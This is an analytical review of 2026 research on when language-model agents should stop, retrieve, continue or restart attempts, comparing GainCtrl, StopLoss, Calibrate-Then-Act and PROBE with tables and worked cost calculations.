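A model may be able to choose well once it has accurate probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests this first with a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can pick a box at once or check boxes before it picks. Each check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount γ between 0 and 1. Once a box has a probability above γ of containing the prize, the agent should pick it, because checking first can earn at most γ.

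They gave the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B 100 of these puzzles, with and without the boxes' probabilities. The table compares its choices with those of a reference policy calculated from the probabilities.

| | Share of puzzles matching the reference policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 0.649 |
| Probabilities given, reasoning on | 94% | 0.625 |
| Probabilities given, reasoning off | 20% | 0.436 |
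| No probabilities, reasoning on | 23% | 0.476 |
| No probabilities, reasoning off | 11% | 0.441 |

The model needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason. This fits the experiment by You and colleagues, in which models that could not reason first often chose badly even when they had the relevant numbers. However, the reference policy may not be perfect. The paper's main text describes it as checking whenever no box has a probability above γ. With three equally likely boxes and γ = 0.4, that policy would check first and earn 0.27 on average, while picking a box at once would earn 0.33.

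In a more realistic task, the model can either answer a factual question from memory or retrieve a document first. If *m* is its chance of being right from memory and *d* its chance with the document, it should retrieve when γ·d is at least *m*. With *d* = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, it should retrieve whenever *m* is 0.72 or less. If the model's stated *m* is 0.85 but the true value is 0.50, it will answer from memory and earn 0.50 on average instead of 0.72.

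Ding and colleagues estimated *m* by correcting the model's stated confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Like a logistic correction, this correction cannot reverse the model's ranking of the questions. They used a single value of *d* for all questions. The difference γ·d − m is a forecast gain, and its error can follow the pattern in the example with two kinds of bug. If retrieval succeeds less often on questions the model finds hard, the method overestimates its benefit on those questions.

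In a programming task, an agent had to load a data file. It could guess the file's format from the filename, or check the format and incur a penalty. The researchers report that reinforcement learning alone did not teach the agent to use the link between filenames and formats reliably. Giving the agent estimated probabilities for the formats improved its choices with and without that training.

### Predicting the gain from outside

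GainCtrl, the predictor built by Zhao and colleagues, estimates the positive-part gain directly, without a forecast from the agent. An agent may make up to 15 independent attempts at a task, and the best result counts. At fixed checkpoints, GainCtrl either lets the current attempt continue or stops it, in which case the agent starts the next one from the beginning.

The predictor estimates the gain g(h, r), the expected amount by which the current attempt will beat a score *r*, with shortfalls counted as zero. To train it, the researchers recorded three complete attempts at each training task. At each checkpoint, they calculated how far the later result exceeded each of ten reference scores, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. If the attempt later reached 0.65, the ten targets were 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and so on down to 0.05, followed by three zeros.

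The predictor needs the whole list because the expected score alone does not determine the expected gain. An attempt certain to reach 0.5 and an attempt with equal chances of reaching 0 and 1 both have an expected score of 0.5. If the agent already has a score of 0.5, the first attempt offers no gain, while the second offers an expected gain of 0.25.

The predictor is a set of 128 decision trees. Each tree sorts the training checkpoints into groups by features such as recent changes in score, repeated actions and the text of the actions so far, and stores each group's average for each of the ten targets. For a new checkpoint, GainCtrl averages the predictions of all the trees. For a reference score between two listed values, it interpolates linearly. For example, if the predicted gain is 0.20 over a score of 0.5 and 0.14 over a score of 0.6, the predicted gain over a score of 0.55 is 0.17.

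There are two versions of GainCtrl. GainCtrl-T measures gain over the score the current attempt would keep if it stopped, while GainCtrl-P measures it over the best score from any attempt so far. Suppose the current attempt stands at 0.3 and will certainly reach 0.6 if it continues, but an earlier attempt scored 0.7. The gain is 0.3 under GainCtrl-T and zero under GainCtrl-P. Zero is the right value for a user who keeps only the best result. The two versions give the same gain on pass-or-fail tasks, because the agent stops making attempts as soon as one succeeds.

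GainCtrl stops an attempt when the predicted gain is at or below a threshold. To choose the threshold, Zhao and colleagues replayed recorded attempts at 200 validation tasks with 42 candidate values. They rejected any value that lowered average quality by more than a set allowance, such as 2%, at any limit from 1 to 15 attempts. Of the remaining values, they chose the one that used the fewest tokens.

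This procedure can hide errors in the predicted gains. If every prediction were twice the true gain, the best threshold would also be twice as high and the decisions would be the same. Large savings therefore show that the predictor ranks checkpoints usefully, but not that it predicts the size of the gain correctly. The threshold also doesn't depend on how many tokens the current attempt is likely to need, although the basic stopping rule does.

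The table shows results on 200 test tasks per environment, with a 2% allowance and up to 15 attempts. ALFWorld consists of text-based household tasks, and WebShop simulates online shopping. FailFast is an existing monitor that uses a small language model to predict failure. The researchers adapted it and chose its thresholds under the same quality limit. Scores run from 0 to 100, and brackets show the share of tokens saved.

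| Environment and agent | All attempts run in full | GainCtrl-P | FailFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 55.3 | 53.1 (48.5%) | 54.0 (14.5%) |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 65.0 | 63.9 (38.2%) | 63.3 (22.8%) |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-6 Luna | 92.0 | 89.9 (44.8%) | 91.3 (1.5%) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 69.5 | 67.5 (72.6%) | 69.0 (59.4%) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 81.0 | 79.0 (65.0%) | 80.5 (41.4%) |
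| ALFWorld, GPT-6 Luna | 80.5 | 79.5 (51.4%) | 78.5 (60.1%) |
| WebShop, Qwen3.5-4B | 36.0 | 34.4 (37.2%) | 34.9 (18.7%) |
| WebShop, Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0 | 32.3 (38.3%) | 32.9 (9.3%) |
| WebShop, GPT-6 Luna | 44.2 | 43.5 (68.0%) | 44.0 (54.6%) |

GainCtrl saved more tokens than FailFast in eight of the nine rows but scored lower in seven. Although validation limited its loss to 2%, its loss on the test tasks exceeded that limit in six rows and reached 4.5% in one.

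At equal quality, GainCtrl-P used 6% to 68% fewer tokens than FailFast, although the researchers chose the quality levels after looking at the test results. Under a common budget, equal to the number of tokens used by five full attempts, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 49.8 in ScienceWorld with GainCtrl-P and 41.4 with full attempts, because ending weak attempts early left tokens for more attempts.

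All these results come from replaying recorded attempts, each of which ran until it ended or reached a fixed step limit. They leave out the overhead of resetting the environment, which could be substantial for an agent that has to rebuild a large repository. Each GainCtrl check itself takes only 7 to 12 milliseconds on one processor thread.

### Predicting failure in one pass

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small language models to recognize coding-agent runs that will fail. They cut complete runs with known results into short excerpts. They labeled excerpts from failed runs "abort" and excerpts from successful runs "continue", or "deliver" if they came from the last two steps.

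During a new run, the monitor reads the step number and the last three actions with their results. In a single pass, without writing an answer, it assigns a probability to each of the three labels. The probability of "abort" is the failure score. Every three steps, starting at step 5, StopLoss averages the scores from several trained copies of the monitor and abandons the run if the average reaches a threshold.

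The researchers set the threshold using the highest score from each successful run in a calibration set, aiming to stop at most 5% of those runs. They used the highest score because a single alarm ends a run. This method does not require the failure score to be a calibrated probability.

An abandoned run gets no credit, so StopLoss is suited to an agent that has no usable patch yet. If the agent has a patch that might pass, a high chance of failure could be a reason to submit the patch rather than abandon the run. The monitor was not trained to compare those two options.

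Liang and colleagues measured the cost per solved task, including the cost of the checks. If *g* is the share of running costs avoided, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and *r* the share of successful runs lost, the new cost per solved task divided by the old one is

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r).

Monitoring lowers the cost per solved task only if *g* is greater than *m* + *r*. The table shows results on two sets of software tasks. Each agent had three judges, which were larger general-purpose models that read the same excerpts. The last column shows the result for the cheapest judge.

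| Tasks and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped | Change with the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% | +8.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% | +10.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% | −29.0% |

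A more accurate monitor can still increase costs. On Sonnet's SWE-bench Verified runs, Claude Opus 5 was the best at distinguishing failing runs from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.747 compared with 0.561 for StopLoss. Using it avoided 16.0% of the running costs, but its checks cost 44.9% as much as the original runs, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%. A StopLoss check, by contrast, cost about $0.00024.

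A lower cost per solved task does not always benefit the user, because it leaves out what a solved task is worth. In the first row of the table, running all 425 tasks to the end cost $28.44 and solved 306. StopLoss saved about $1.55 after the cost of its checks but lost three successes. If a solved task is worth more than about 50 cents, the user would have been better off letting every run finish. In the third row, StopLoss lost 40 of 144 successes.

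The third row also shows that a threshold may not transfer well to new tasks. The researchers had set the threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna on a third set of tasks. It stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, although the monitor's AUROC was nearly the same on both (0.622 and 0.614). The researchers suggest that longer runs contribute to the difference, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. But the median successful run had 13 steps (three checks) on Verified and 16 steps (four checks) on Pro. If the rate of false alarms per check were constant and independent, a fourth check would raise the share of successful runs stopped from 1.0% to only about 1.3%. Higher failure scores on SWE-bench Pro are therefore probably the main cause.

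### Continue the attempt or start again

StopLoss can end a run, but it doesn't estimate how much a fresh attempt would gain. The formula in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* for choosing between continuing and restarting needs s(K), the chance of solving a problem within *K* blocks of reasoning. To forecast this chance, the researchers divide a solution into discovery, which is finding a workable strategy, and execution, which is turning that strategy into a complete proof. Let *α* be the chance of finding a strategy in any one block of reasoning, and ε(j) the chance of completing the proof within *j* blocks, counting the block in which the model finds the strategy. Then

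s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) · ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K.

Two models with the same success rate in one block can call for different decisions after a failed block. Suppose the first finds a strategy 10% of the time and then always completes the proof in the same block. Allowing another block after a failure adds 0.09 to its overall chance of success, whether it continues or restarts. The second model finds a strategy 20% of the time, completes the proof in the same block half the time, and otherwise finishes it in the next block. It also succeeds 10% of the time in one block, but continuing adds 0.18 and restarting adds only 0.09, because a failed block may have left it halfway through a correct proof.

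To estimate execution, the researchers gave each model a correct strategy in at most 25 words and recorded how long it took to finish the proof. They tested four models on 57 problems, three times each, using blocks of 200,000 tokens. Given the strategy, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs in the first block. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 in the first block and 153 by the eighth. Including execution therefore made the forecasts for Opus much more accurate, reducing the typical error in the predicted number of solutions from 7.2 to 2.9 for runs of one long attempt. For GPT-5.5, assuming the same chance of success in every block worked better.

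After each of the first seven blocks, the researchers used the forecasts to choose between continuing and restarting for one more block. The next table shows regret, the number of solved trials lost by not making the better choice on each problem. A model's best fixed choice is either always continuing or always restarting, whichever had less regret. The average regret of these fixed choices was 1.79.

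| Model | Forecast rule | Always restart | Always continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.76 | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 3.14 | 2.24 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 9.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 3.14 |
| Average | 1.50 | 2.13 | 4.30 |

The forecast rule did better than the best fixed choice for three models and worse for Muse Spark. Its average advantage was only about 0.3 solved trials out of 171, and the researchers used other recorded attempts to estimate the results of restarting instead of running the restarts.

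The method is also impractical for a new problem. It used 24 short attempts and three long ones with the strategy supplied, up to 9.6 million tokens per problem. Someone who can supply a correct strategy is also already close to a solution. The researchers therefore tried forecasting without a strategy for the test problem, using execution measured on other problems. For Opus, the typical error of this forecast was 5.0 solutions, compared with 3.4 when they used the test problem's own strategy and 6.2 when they ignored execution.

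### A bound on the time to success

A system can give an upper bound on how long success will take instead of predicting a gain. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) proposed PROBE, which sets such a bound before each task. If the target is 90%, the number of interactions needed should fall within the bound on 90% of tasks. As tasks arrive, PROBE raises later bounds when one is too low and lowers them slightly when one is high enough. For a 90% target, each increase is nine times the size of each decrease, so the adjustments balance when one bound in ten is too low.

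The difficulty is that nobody knows how long a stopped run would have needed. PROBE therefore chooses at random which tasks to run up to the bound, and it accounts for the others with an estimate. Let *π* be the probability of running a task, *ρ* a model's estimate of the chance that the bound is too short, and *e* the actual result, 1 if the bound is too short and 0 if it isn't. PROBE uses *ρ* when it does not run the task and

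ρ + (e − ρ) / π

when it does. On average this equals the true chance that the bound is too short, even if *ρ* is wrong. A good estimate only reduces the noise. PROBE also chooses *π* for each task to keep expected use of the agent within a budget.

The 90% target applies to the average over a stream of tasks, not to each task. Bounds that always hold on 80 easy tasks and hold half the time on 20 hard ones would therefore meet it. The guarantee also subtracts a margin for uncertainty. If *π* can be as low as 0.25 and the user wants 95% confidence, one part of the margin is about 1.6 percentage points after 100,000 tasks but 16 after 1,000, which alone would reduce the guaranteed average from 90% to about 74%. Other terms can raise or lower that figure. If more than 10% of the tasks are impossible for the agent, no finite bounds can reach 90%.

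In tests on recorded software work, document retrieval and instruction following, the bounds held in close to the targeted 90% of cases. A predictor without the correction set them too short, and a simpler correction made them longer than necessary. For the software tasks, the researchers used the number of interactions logged in each run. A bound like this can help a user plan, but it doesn't show whether continuing is worthwhile, because a run that has passed its 90% bound, though unusually long, may be one step from success.

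### What the methods need and what they save

The savings in the table are not directly comparable, because GainCtrl's are relative to running up to 15 attempts in full, while StopLoss's are relative to a single run. A dash means the main result is not a saving.

| Method | Data needed | Saving | Successes or score lost | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic correction | 500 graded answers | – | Far fewer answers shown | Still improved the forecasts, but did worse than refusing every question |
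| Report card (RPRA) | Graded answers on each kind of task | – | – | No grade to consult for an unlisted kind |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | Graded answers, or examples of file formats | Reward of 0.625 instead of 0.476 on the box puzzle | – | Needs probabilities for the new task |
| GainCtrl-P | About 5,700 to 9,700 recorded attempts per agent and environment | 37% to 73% of tokens | 1.2% to 4.5% of the score | A separate predictor for each agent and environment |
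| StopLoss | Runs on 4,867 tasks, plus successful runs to set the threshold | Up to 31% of the cost per solved task | 0% to 28% of successes | Ranking transferred better than the threshold |
| Discovery and execution | Up to 9.6 million tokens per problem and a correct strategy | – | 1.50 solved trials on average | Less accurate without the new problem's strategy |
| PROBE | A first predictor, then each new task | – | – | Adjusts as tasks arrive |

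A threshold is easier to replace than a predictor. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Liang and colleagues reused the monitor they had trained on GPT runs and reset only the threshold, using 76 successful Claude runs from the two benchmarks used for testing. StopLoss then kept 91.6% of Claude's successes on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 72.2% of GPT-5.6 Luna's with a threshold set on other tasks. The agents differ, so the new threshold may not explain the whole difference. Still, a user who moves StopLoss to a new repository would be wise to collect a few dozen successful runs there and reset the threshold before letting it stop any runs.

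Building a predictor like GainCtrl is worthwhile only for someone with a lot of similar work. The ALFWorld version used 9,660 recorded attempts to train the predictor and set the threshold. If those attempts cost as much as later ones, and the predictor halves the cost of each later attempt, the user has to run more than 19,000 further attempts to break even. A company that already keeps complete logs of its agents' runs can avoid much of this cost, but it will still lack the outcomes of runs that someone stopped early.
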